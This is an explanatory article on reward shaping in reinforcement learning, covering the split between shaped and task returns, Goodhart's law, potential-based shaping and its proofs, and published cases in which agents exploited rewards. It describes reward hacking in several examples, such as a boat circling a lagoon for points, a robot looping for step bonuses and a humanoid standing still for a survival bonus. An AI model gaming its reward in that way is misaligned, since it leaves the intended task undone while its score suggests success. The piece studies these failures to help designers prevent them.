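# Shaped Rewards and Goodhart's Law: Why Agents Should Be Judged on the Unshaped Objective

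## What is a shaped reward, and what does its score leave out?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. Whatever the agent acts on, such as a game, a simulated road or a physical room, is its environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. One attempt at the task is an episode, and the sum of the rewards over an episode is the return. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, describes the agent's goal as a policy that maximises the expected return. The goal refers to the expected return because most tasks involve chance, so the same policy can earn different returns on different attempts.

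Many algorithms also discount future rewards. They multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1 (0.99 is common), so earlier rewards count for more.

Somebody has to write the reward function, the formula that turns states and actions into rewards. A beginner rarely succeeds, so it learns little from the most obvious reward function, which rewards only success. Murphy calls such a reward sparse because it is zero for almost every state and action, and the agent gets feedback only when it happens to reach the goal. A related problem arises in driving, where much of the value of a drive depends on whether the car arrives. After an hour on the road, it is hard to work out which of several thousand earlier actions deserve the credit.

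In reward shaping, designers add small rewards for behaviour that usually leads to success, or small penalties for behaviour that usually doesn't, hoping that the agent will learn faster. The practice is common. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, surveyed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and judged that 13 of them shaped the reward. Some rewarded the car for staying near the centre of the lane, passing other vehicles or steering straight.

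### The return identity

Call the reward that scores the task itself the task reward, R. Call the added bonus or penalty the shaping term, F. The agent trains on their sum, the shaped reward:

R′ = R + F

To get the return, add up the shaped reward over the steps t of an episode, with discounting if the designer uses it, and then separate the two kinds of term:

G′ = Σ γᵗ(Rₜ + Fₜ) = Σ γᵗRₜ + Σ γᵗFₜ = G + H

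G′ is the shaped return, G is the unshaped return, and H is the part of G′ that comes from the shaping term. The derivation only splits a sum in two, so it holds for any episode, policy and shaping term, however the agent learned. It also holds for expected returns, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

The consequence is easy to state and easy to forget. Compare two policies, or one agent before and after further training:

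change in G′ = change in G + change in H

The shaped return is the sum of the task return and the bonuses, so it doesn't show how much came from each. If it rises by 5, the agent may have gained 5 on the task with no change in bonuses, made no progress on the task and collected 5 more in bonuses, or lost 20 on the task and collected 25 more in bonuses. Whenever the extra bonus exceeds the loss on the task, the shaped return ranks the worse policy higher.

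Not every shaping term is harmful. If H were the same constant for every policy, the shaped return would rank policies exactly as the unshaped return does. Designers can arrange this with potential-based shaping, which builds F from changes in a number assigned to each state, but shaping terms don't have this property automatically. Murphy gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and might learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win.

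### Two robots

Suppose a robot starts 8 steps from a goal. The task reward is 10 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. The designer worries that the robot will never find the goal by wandering, so he adds a bonus of 1 for every step that brings it nearer. A step away earns nothing. Rewards are not discounted, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

Robot A walks to the goal. Robot B takes one step forward, one step back, and repeats this until time runs out. Half of its 100 steps bring it nearer, so it collects the bonus 50 times.

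| | Unshaped return | Return from the bonus | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Robot B | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The shaped return ranks B first, although B has not done the task and the task reward ranks A first. B overtakes A after only 37 steps, when it has collected 19 bonuses. Discounting with γ = 0.99 doesn't change the ranking, since A's shaped return is then about 17.0 and B's is about 31.9.

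A robot can earn a higher shaped return than B. If it dithers for 92 steps and then walks to the goal in the last 8, it earns 54 in bonuses and 10 for arriving, and this total of 64 is the highest shaped return possible in 100 steps. Its unshaped return is 10, the same as A's, but its shaped return is more than three times A's. An agent with a high shaped return may therefore have failed completely at the task or succeeded completely, and we can't tell which from the total alone.

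This bonus gives the robot a point for each step forward but takes none away for each step back. That fault is easy to see once someone points it out, but it can be much harder to see in a bonus with a dozen terms, on a task with thousands of states.

### Goodhart's law

Economists call a closely related problem Goodhart's law. In a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical pattern will usually "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart (2006) returned to the same wording in an article on inflation and the European Central Bank. In an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*, he called the warning "a throwaway line in a speech" and noted that it is better known than hundreds of his more serious articles.

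The version of Goodhart's law that most people know comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart. In 1997, she wrote about audits in British universities that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Goodhart's sentence is about a correlation that holds while nobody interferes but breaks when a central bank pushes on one quantity in order to move the other. Strathern's is about measurement. Once people aim at a number, it becomes a poor guide to whatever it used to indicate. Strathern's popular wording applies directly to shaped rewards, because the mistake is to use the shaped return first as the target of training and then as the measure of what training achieved. Goodhart's wording helps explain why that goes wrong. Among robots that walk more or less sensibly, steps towards the goal and arrivals at the goal go together. Training on the shaped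 reward favours the steps, and Robot B ends up taking 50 of them without reaching the goal.

Read literally, though, the popular wording claims too much. It would condemn the task reward as well, as soon as an agent trained on it. Knox and colleagues quote the sentence with the word "proxy" inserted before "measure", and this is a real improvement. A proxy is a measure that stands in for the thing that matters because it is easier to compute or to learn from, and it is the distance between the two that an agent can exploit. (Formal accounts of the law in learning agents distinguish several ways in which the link can fail.)

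### Shaped reward, task reward, intended outcome

So far we have treated the task reward as the true measure of success, but it usually captures only part of what the designer wants. Suppose the designer built the robot to carry medicine to a patient waiting at the goal. The intended outcome is that the patient gets the medicine. The task reward is 10 for arriving, and the shaped reward is 10 for arriving plus 1 for each step nearer. Robot B shows the difference between the shaped reward and the task reward. A robot that drops the medicine on the way shows a second difference, between the task reward and the intended outcome, because it still earns the full 10 for arriving even though the patient gets no medicine.

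These two gaps need different remedies, though people often confuse them. The designer wrote the shaping term F, so a computer can log it separately from the task reward R and recover the unshaped return exactly. Subtraction can't recover the intended outcome from the task reward, because nobody has written down the missing part. This second gap can arise without a shaping term. In a mild example from Knox and colleagues, a car rewarded for progress towards its destination, but not for its passengers' experience, can accelerate and jerk its way there. Murphy repeats an extreme example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a thought experiment in which an agent rewarded for making paper clips turns the whole world into a paper clip factory.

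Earning high reward without bringing about the intended outcome is usually called reward hacking. The term covers both gaps, so a reader can't tell from it alone which one was involved. Knox and colleagues object to the term because it unfairly implies that the agent is at fault, when the agent has correctly optimised a flawed function.

The line between R and F can also be hard to draw in practice. Driving, unlike a board game, has no official objective, so a researcher may write a single formula without separating the task from the hints. Knox and colleagues condense the advice of two standard textbooks into a rule that helps tell them apart: "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". Fuel cost is part of the task because it is an outcome that people care about in itself. A penalty for changing lanes is a hint because it targets a behaviour that sometimes goes with bad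 driving, and it discourages a car from moving over to give room to an unpredictable pedestrian.

The test matters most when terms conflict. If fuel and collisions both belong to the task reward and are weighted correctly, an agent that burns extra fuel to avoid a crash has made a good trade, and its total goes up. An agent that gives up some safety to collect more reward for lane-keeping may also raise its total, even though its driving has got worse.

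### The designer's measure and the agent's reward

Work by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg gives good reasons not to train agents on the task reward alone. They start from the premise that the reward an agent learns from is different from the measure its designer uses to judge it, and that the designer should choose the reward to serve that measure.

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) takes the idea from evolution. Evolution selects animals for reproductive success, yet animals find food, play and exploration rewarding in themselves. In the paper's formal version, a fitness function scores the agent's whole history, and the designer chooses from a set of candidate reward functions. The optimal reward function is the candidate that gives the highest expected fitness when the agent learns from it. The designer therefore searches for a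 reward function that leads to fitness, and within that search the agent looks for behaviour that earns reward.

In one experiment, Singh and his co-authors placed an agent on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each time step it was not hungry. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tested 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every reward function that produced more fitness than the best one based on fitness alone included a penalty for thirst, even though thirst did not directly affect fitness. The size of the penalty was critical, with the best results at 0.04 and in a narrow range around it. Some other reward functions made not being thirsty too rewarding. Their agents were free of thirst far more of the time but achieved low fitness, so ranking agents by time without thirst would have picked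 the wrong one.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that a separate internal reward can make up for an agent's limits. They distinguish this reward from the designer's objective reward, and they score every agent on the objective return, whichever reward it learned from. In a small maze of three dead-end corridors, the agent had to find a worm that reappeared at the end of a different corridor each time the agent ate it. An agent that could plan 8 steps ahead could always plan a path to the worm, and for that agent no internal reward did better than the objective reward. An agent with a shorter horizon often found no reward in its plans and moved at random. A bonus for actions it had not tried recently made it search systematically, and in some cases this improved its performance as much as two extra steps of planning. They conjecture that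 an agent without limits would gain nothing from a separate reward.

The benefit can be very large. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues used a harder version of the maze, in which the agent could not see the worm until it stood on the same square. Over lifetimes of 10,000 steps, an agent that learned from the designer's measure alone ate about 1 worm on average, because it kept predicting food where it had found food before and got stuck. An agent that moved at random ate about 60, and one that learned from the best reward function in the search ate about 409.

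That reward function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to trying something not tried recently. The 409 worms added about 60 points to the agent's lifetime return, while the bonus could add nearly a point on each of the 10,000 steps. Although this reward function produced by far the best forager, its return would have been a very poor measure of how many worms the agent ate.

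## When does shaping leave the best behaviour unchanged?

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. They warn that the second task is harder than it looks, because the agent has to stay upright and head for the goal at the same time. At first, they gave the agent a bonus when it rode towards the goal and no penalty when it rode in the other direction. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

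*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) retells a similar case from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). A soccer-playing robot earned a bonus for touching the ball, and it learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate.

Both agents had found a loop. The bicycle passes through the same positions on every lap, earning a bonus when it moves nearer to the goal and losing nothing when it moves away. The soccer robot alternates between touching the ball and not touching it. If the bonuses around a loop of states add up to more than zero, the agent can keep collecting them for as long as the episode lasts without making progress on the task.

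*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the 1999 paper, simplifies the bicycle example to a short row of states. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. The designer then adds 3 for each step toward the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so going forward and back earns a total of 1 instead of −2. With no time limit, an agent earns more by going back and forth forever than by going to the goal.

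The designer can fix this by subtracting 3 from the reward for each step back. Going forward and back then gives a total reward of −2, as it did before shaping.

### The theorem and its proof

Potential-based shaping applies the same repair to any task. The designer assigns a number Φ(s) to each state s and pays the agent for changes in that number. When the agent moves from s to s′, the shaping term is

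F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The function Φ, called the potential function, works like altitude. A hiker who returns to her starting point has climbed as far as she has descended, whatever her route.

Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping gives policy invariance, meaning that a policy is optimal for the shaped reward if and only if it is optimal for the task reward. This holds for any potential, even one filled with random numbers, although the agent might then take much longer to find an optimal policy.

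The proof needs only a sum. Take an episode that runs through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. The return from the shaping term, H, is

H = [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁), and the second takes γΦ(s₁) away again. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to the potential of every other state in the middle of the episode. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, and only its two ends survive:

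H = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Suppose for now that the term for the last state is zero. In a task that never ends, it shrinks to zero by itself, provided that γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Then

G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because it is in s₀ before it takes its first action. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy that starts there by the same amount, so the policy with the highest shaped return also has the highest unshaped return. The same holds if we start the sum at any later state s. Shaping shifts the value of every action available in s by −Φ(s), so the best action remains the best.

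Klassen points out that the shift applies to every policy, not only the best one. A policy whose expected return is within 0.1 of the best under the shaped reward is therefore also within 0.1 of the best under the task reward. This makes the result more useful, since trained agents are rarely perfect.

### In what sense must shaping take this form?

Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant never changes the best policy. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) also gives a converse result, that any other change that isn't potential-based may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the task. Shaping terms of other forms may be harmless in some tasks, but the designer can't know that one is safe without knowing something about the task.

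The one-sided bonus from the two-robot example illustrates this. The task reward in that example has no penalty for time, so the robot that dithers before walking to the goal loses no task reward. Now suppose that each step carries a penalty of 0.1. Dithering still gives the highest shaped return, now 54, but the robot's unshaped return falls from 10 to 0, while a robot that walks straight to the goal gets 9.2. The bonus is the same in both tasks, but it makes the best-trained robot worse at the task only when there is a penalty for each step.

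Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a different argument for why the form matters. He describes a policy by how often it is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The total shaping reward is then the sum of F weighted by these frequencies. If F has the potential-based form, the frequencies cancel and leave only the negative of the starting states' average potential, which the policy cannot change. With a different F, the frequencies generally stay in the sum, and the designer would have to tune F to the task's transition probabilities to remove them.

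Even a small departure matters, such as leaving out γ and writing F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s). In a task with γ = 0.99, a robot that steps forward and then back gains 1 point and loses 1 point a step later. The later loss is discounted to 0.99, so the robot again gains from the loop, although only by 0.01 points.

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the 1999 result by showing that potential-based shaping remains the only safe addition even when the designer has certain kinds of knowledge about how actions change the state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes, for each individual task, the full set of reward changes that preserve its best policies.

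### The end of an episode

So far we have assumed that the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) is zero. Most training runs consist of episodes that stop when the agent reaches a goal or time runs out, and then the term need not be zero. The agent's actions also affect which state it ends in, so if end states have different potentials, the agent can raise its shaped return by choosing where to stop.

Grześ illustrates the problem with an agent that can go to either of two goals. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. The starting state has a potential of zero. With shaping and a discount factor of γ, the first goal is worth 100 + 10γ and the second is worth 1,000γ. The agent should therefore prefer the second goal whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Nearly every discount factor in common use is well above that.

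His remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode stops. For the two robots, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal and γ = 1. Both start 8 steps away, so Φ(s₀) = −8. Robot A ends at the goal, where the potential is already zero, and Robot B is back where it started when its time runs out.

| | Unshaped return | Shaped return, potential set to zero at the end | Shaped return, potential left as it is | Shaped return, last bonus dropped |
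|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 10 | 18 | 18 | 17 |
| Robot B | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

If the designer sets the potential to zero, each robot's shaped return is exactly 8 higher than its unshaped return, so A leads by 10 on both measures. If the designer doesn't, A still gains 8 but B gains nothing, so A's shaped lead grows to 18. A wins either way here, but an unequal offset can also reverse the order, as Grześ's example with two goals shows.

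The last column of the table shows a fix that Grześ suggested in his 2010 doctoral thesis and later found to fail. The fix sets the shaping reward for the final step to zero and leaves the potentials unchanged. The problem then moves back one step, because the states just before the end can also have unequal potentials.

The correct repair gives Robot B 7 points of shaping when it runs out of time, which looks odd but makes its shaping total equal to A's. On its hundredth step, B moves from 7 steps away to 8, and the shaping term is 0 − (−7) = 7. B had collected only 1 point of shaping by then, so its total becomes 8, the same as A collected on its way to the goal.

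A state in which one episode times out should keep its normal potential in episodes that continue past it. If γ = 1, all end states could share some constant potential other than zero, but with discounting, that constant's contribution to the return would depend on how long the episode lasted. Ng and his co-authors ruled out shaping rewards for actions taken in goal states, but a goal state's potential still affects the reward for the step that leads into it.

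The same mistake can mislead several agents at once. Grześ describes a game in which the first agent can either take a payoff of 9 or continue to a second round, where the two agents get 10 if their choices match and −10 if they don't. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. No pair of strategies that ends in a mismatch is an equilibrium, because the first agent could gain by taking the 9. But if the designer gives the mismatch a large enough potential and doesn't set it to zero when the game ends, a pair of strategies that leads to the mismatch becomes an equilibrium.

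### The policy survives but the number doesn't

Potential-based shaping removes the danger that the best-trained agent will be good at collecting bonuses but bad at the task. The shaped return still doesn't measure performance on the task, since Robot B has a shaped return of 8 and has accomplished nothing.

Because the shaped return is the unshaped return minus Φ(s₀), it depends on the potential that the designer happened to choose. Here are the two robots under three potentials, all set to zero at the end of an episode:

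| Potential in states before the end | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the distance to the goal | 18 | 8 |
| Minus ten times the distance | 90 | 80 |
| 10 everywhere | 0 | −10 |

A is 10 points ahead in every row, as the theorem guarantees. Returns from different rows can't be compared, because a robot that never reaches the goal scores 80 with the second potential, while a robot that walks straight there scores 18 with the first. If two laboratories designed their own potentials and published only shaped returns, readers couldn't tell whose agent was better.

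The shaped return also depends on the starting state. With the first potential, a robot that starts 3 steps from the goal and walks straight to it scores 13, while one that starts 8 steps away scores 18, though both do the task perfectly. If a designer begins training with the robot near the goal and moves the start further away as it improves, the average shaped return will rise even if the robot reaches the goal exactly as often as before.

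When the potential, the starting states and the treatment of endings are the same for every agent, the expected shaped return ranks the agents correctly, and the differences between their scores are also correct.

### An agent that is still learning

The theorem compares policies but doesn't cover how an agent gets from one to another or how long that takes. An agent that stops training early may have learned very different things under two potentials, even though the best policy is the same under both.

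*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) helps explain this. Many agents learn a Q-value for each action in each state, which estimates the return they will get if they take that action and then act as well as they can. The paper proves that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates throughout learning as an unshaped agent whose initial Q-values already include the potential. A fixed potential is in effect a first guess about which states are valuable, so learning is faster if the guess is good and slower if the agent has to unlearn it.

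Ng and colleagues suggested using an estimate of each state's true value as the potential. They tested the idea on a grid where each step gave a reward of −1 and the agent's moves went in the intended direction 80% of the time. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the total reward from the remaining steps. Shaping with this potential substantially reduced learning time. In a harder version, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential increased with each flag collected.

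Shaping can fail even with a perfect potential, because learning also depends on the agent's starting Q-values. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used the exact value of each state as the potential on a 25 × 25 grid. The best action in any state then earns a shaped reward of zero, and every other action earns less. Agents whose Q-values all started at 1 did not converge within 100,000 training steps, and neither did agents that started at −1. If the estimates start too high, the agent has to try every action, perhaps several times, before it can recognise the best one. If they start too low, a poor action tried early looks better than the untried ones, so the agent keeps choosing it. Agents that started at zero converged quickly but took much longer to become stable, and changing the starting value by just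 0.01 solved that problem.

Müller and Kudenko go on to ask how large a potential should be. They consider tasks that pay a reward g for reaching the goal and r for every other step, with all Q-values starting at Q₀. They want the agent's very first updates to encourage reaching the goal and to discourage ending the episode anywhere else. For this, the potential of each state before the end has to satisfy

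r − (1 − γ)Q₀ < Φ(s) < g − (1 − γ)Q₀

The range is only as wide as the gap between g and r. In a task with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the range of potentials across the whole environment is therefore less than 1. If the state next to the goal had a potential of 5, the step into the goal would give a reward of 1 − 5 = −4, and the agent's first success would teach it to avoid the goal. More experience would correct the mistake, since timing out next to the goal gives a reward of −5, but that might take a long time.

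The potential in the two-robot example fails this test. It equals minus the distance to the goal, so it is negative everywhere except at the goal, which is why Robot B received 7 points for running out of time. If Robot B's Q-values start at zero, an early time-out far from the goal looks like a success. Adding 9 to the potential of every non-terminal state fixes this. The reward is then 2 for reaching the goal from one step away and −2 for running out of time 7 steps away. The shaped returns become 9 for A and −1 for B, so the gap between them is still 10.

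Müller and Kudenko mainly propose shifting the potential by a constant. In tasks with discounting, the right shift cancels the effect of the starting Q-values and the ordinary step reward on every move except those that end an episode, where it can change the reward by a large amount. For example, if each step has a reward of −1, γ = 0.99 and the Q-values start at zero, the shift cancels the reward for each ordinary step but adds 100 to the reward for ending the episode, however it ends. Müller and Kudenko therefore warn that the method suits some tasks poorly, particularly those with short episodes and those where it matters which end state the agent reaches.

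Discounting also limits potentials that vary smoothly. With γ = 0.99, a move from a state with a potential of 50 to one with a potential of 50.5 earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × 50.5 − 50 = −0.005, so the agent receives a small penalty for a small improvement. Over a whole episode the penalties cancel out, as the proof requires, but an agent in its first few thousand steps can learn only from the individual rewards.

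### Potentials that change during training

Designers often want the potential to improve as the agent learns more. In 2012, Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed that it can change over time without affecting the best policy, as long as each step uses

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

Here Φₜ is the potential when the agent arrived in s, and Φₜ₊₁ is the potential when it arrived in s′. The shaping reward adds the potential of s′ on this step and subtracts it on the next, and the two values must be the same. If a program uses the current potential for both states and updates it between steps, it adds the old value for s′ and subtracts the new one. If the potential of s′ has fallen, the difference stays in the agent's return. The size of the difference depends on which states the agent visits, so the agent can increase its return by visiting states whose potential is falling.

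Such mismatches arise easily in modern training systems. Many of these systems keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps from which the agent learns repeatedly, and a stored step may include a bonus calculated from an outdated potential. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of shaping methods that change during training, lists replay buffers and reward rescaling among the features of current systems that affect whether the guarantee holds.

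One published guarantee for changing potentials turned out to be false. In 2015, Anna Harutyunyan and three co-authors proposed dynamic potential-based advice, a way to turn any advice into a potential. People can easily say "going right is good here" but find it hard to write a function whose differences match that advice, so the method learns the function. While the agent learns the task, it also learns a potential Φ(s, a) for each action in each state, using the advice with its sign reversed as the reward. Once these values settle, the agent's bonus, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), equals the original advice on average.

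If the potential depends on the action, shaping shifts the value of each action by −Φ(s, a). This shift differs between actions and can change which one looks best, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before it chooses. Harutyunyan and her co-authors argued that the correction is the potential's initial value, Φ₀, so an agent that starts with Φ₀ = 0 has nothing to add back.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-authored, identified the error. The telescoping sum leaves the potential of the state and action where the sum begins. This is Φ₀ for the first action of training, but for an action at a later time t it is Φₜ, which the advice has by then changed from zero. An agent that ignores Φₜ can settle on the wrong action in every state after the first.

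Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this on a grid of four squares. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal, and the advice rewarded it for moving away from the goal. An agent without advice learned the shortest route. An agent using the 2015 method did not, even with more exploration at the start of training. When they added the correct term, Φₜ, the agent recovered and found the best route despite the bad advice. The original experiments had used only helpful advice, for which the method does speed up learning, so they could not have exposed the flaw.

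Given good advice on the same grid, an agent using the corrected method learned more slowly than one with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues trace this to the changing potential Φ, which good advice keeps pushing further below zero for the actions it recommends. The agent adds back the latest, most negative value, but it earned its bonuses under earlier, less negative ones, so the net effect discourages the recommended actions.

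In their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping, the agent learns its Q-values from the task reward only. When it chooses an action, it adds a preference for the advice, with a weight that falls steadily to zero during training. The agent recovered from bad advice on the small grid. With good advice, it learned faster than an unadvised agent on a 20 × 20 grid and on a task of balancing a pole on a cart. The comparison favours the method somewhat, because Behboudian and colleagues chose how fast the weight should fall according to the quality of the advice, and a designer who already knew that the advice was bad wouldn't use it. On the small grid, the weight fell to zero ten times faster for bad advice than for good.

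### Exploration bonuses

Researchers often reward agents for exploring, for instance with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states or encountering events they fail to predict. Such a bonus depends on the agent's history, because the same state yields a large bonus on the first visit and a very small one on the hundredth. No fixed potential over states can reproduce this, so the 1999 theorem doesn't apply.

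The best-known failure is the noisy television. If an agent is rewarded for seeing what it can't predict, a screen that shows random images keeps giving it reward indefinitely, and the agent may stop in front of it and abandon the task. Researchers produced this failure deliberately by placing such a screen in a simulated maze. Forbes and colleagues note that it also happens by accident, and that a programmer who trained an agent to play Pokémon ran into a version of it.

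Shrinking the bonus until the bad behaviour stops is the usual response, but it doesn't guarantee that the best policies are preserved, and it weakens whatever help the bonus was giving. Forbes and colleagues extend the telescoping argument to potentials that can depend on almost anything, including everything the agent has done in all its previous episodes. They derive a condition at the boundary of each episode that is sufficient to preserve the best policies, and they use it to convert existing exploration bonuses into potential-based form. The conversion assumes that a bonus doesn't depend on the agent's future actions. This rules out most bonuses for "empowerment", which reward an agent for being able to influence what happens next.

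They tested the conversion in two small simulated environments, one where the agent has to find a key and open a door, and one where it has to walk along the edge of a cliff. The converted bonuses kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and sometimes also sped up training.

This protection matters most when the agent trains long enough to get close to the best policy, since that is the policy the protection preserves. In Singh et al.'s harder maze, where agents' lifetimes were short, the best reward function included an uncorrected exploration bonus.

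## How have agents earned the reward without doing the task?

The bicycle that rode in circles and the soccer robot that vibrated beside the ball were collecting bonuses their designers had added to aid training. Agents also find actions they can repeat for points when the score was not designed as a training aid, most famously in a boat race.

### A boat that didn't need to finish

In the OpenAI blog post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that learned to play the video game CoastRunners. Most people think the goal of the game is to finish a boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points only by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing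 games.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Along the way it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than a boat could by completing the course normally. The post gives no count of finished races.

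OpenAI added no shaping term here. It trained the agent on the game's own score as a proxy for racing. DeepMind (2020) instead calls the points for targets a shaping reward that changed the best policy, which is understandable because the targets lie along the route and hitting them usually goes with racing. The difference affects the remedy, because if the score is the whole task reward, the shaping term F is zero, and subtracting it still leaves the agent 20% ahead of the humans.

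Turning the points into a potential-based bonus wouldn't have helped either. With no separate reward for finishing, every policy would earn the same total from a given starting state, so the agent would have nothing to learn. Someone first had to specify what the score left out, such as the boat's finishing time or its place in the race.

Clark and Amodei suggest several other sources for the missing information. The agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the course. People could also rate its episodes, and Clark and Amodei think a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. Or the agent could infer a "common sense" reward from many similar games. They warn that this last method can also go wrong, because an agent that has played many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road matters little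 even when the stakes are higher.

### A brick that turned over

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) tried to train a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. An agent rewarded only for stacking the bricks made no progress, because random movements almost never stack them.

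They therefore rewarded the stages on the way. In their most detailed design, the reward at each step rose with the stage the arm had reached:

| Stage | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Fingers approaching the first brick | 0 to 0.125 |
| Brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Held brick approaching the place where it should go | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

When rewarded only for grasping and stacking, the arm learned to grasp, but very slowly. Adding a reward for reaching the brick made it learn to grasp much sooner, but it then stopped improving. It learned the whole task only when the reward also increased smoothly as the held brick got closer to its target position.

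Popov and colleagues also describe three designs that failed in unexpected ways. In one, the arm flipped the brick because the program calculated the grasping reward from "the wrong reference point on the brick". They don't say which point, but one on the underside would fit, since it rises when the brick turns over, even if the arm never lifts it. In describing the final reward, they say the brick can be 3 cm above the table only if the arm is holding it. That assumption is sensible for the brick as a whole but may not hold for a single point on it.

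In another design, the arm learned a grip that earned the reaching and grasping rewards but was unsuitable for stacking. In the third, it picked up the brick but never stacked it, because stacking would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

The arm in this third case was holding the brick, so the measurement was correct. But its policy may not have earned the most reward available. With the values in the table, an arm that holds the brick right beside its place for a whole attempt earns at most 0.5 × 150 = 75, and Popov and colleagues found that policies with an average return above 100 stacked the bricks reliably. A learning agent, however, has to give up the grasping reward before it can discover the larger one. The gap between 75 and 100 also makes this return more informative than most shaped returns, because reaching and holding alone can't raise it above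 75.

The only evidence given for the three failures is a video, with no scores. The finished agent was tested directly on stacking, and it succeeded in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

In the same experiments, Popov and colleagues also trained agents with a reward for stacked bricks alone. They started each attempt partway through a successful run, after a trained controller had done a random number of steps. All the agents trained this way learned the task within a million steps. The method needs a controller or a person who can already do the task, but it leaves no intermediate reward for the agent to exploit.

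### A humanoid that stood still

Many researchers test learning methods on simulated bodies that have to learn to walk. A popular set of these tasks, from the software library OpenAI Gym, uses the MuJoCo physics simulator. Several of the tasks include a survival bonus, a fixed reward for every time step on which the body hasn't fallen over. For the humanoid, the bonus is 5 points per step.

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) point out in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* that a humanoid standing still for 1,000 steps earns 5,000 points, minus a small penalty for the effort of staying upright. If it falls forward at the end, it earns more than 5,000.

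Researchers often compare methods by how many episodes each needs to reach a threshold score. For the humanoid, one group used a threshold of 2,500, which the humanoid can reach by standing for about 500 steps. Another used 5,280, only about 280 points more than the humanoid earns by standing still for the whole episode. Mania and colleagues considered neither threshold a meaningful test of walking and used 6,000, as an earlier group had done.

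The bonus also affected what their agents learned. Their method makes small random changes to the policy's parameters, runs the altered policies and moves the parameters towards the ones that earned more. When the training reward included the bonus, the method found policies that made the simulated bodies stand still for a thousand steps. This happened because a humanoid that tries to walk and falls after 100 steps misses out on 4,500 points of bonus, far more than a few clumsy steps forward are likely to earn.

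Mania and colleagues suspect the bonus was meant to help policies that choose actions partly at random. The randomness keeps the body moving, so these policies are less likely to get stuck standing still. Their own policies had no randomness, so the researchers subtracted the bonus during training.

But they kept the survival bonus for evaluation, because the benchmark's standard score includes it and they wanted to compare their results with others'. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which designers add a bonus for training and should leave it out of evaluation. Their best humanoid policies averaged over 11,500 points, the highest score reported at the time. If such a humanoid stays up for all 1,000 steps, 5,000 of those points are the survival bonus and about 6,500 come from everything else. Readers can subtract the bonus themselves because it is a known constant, but only if they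 know the score includes it.

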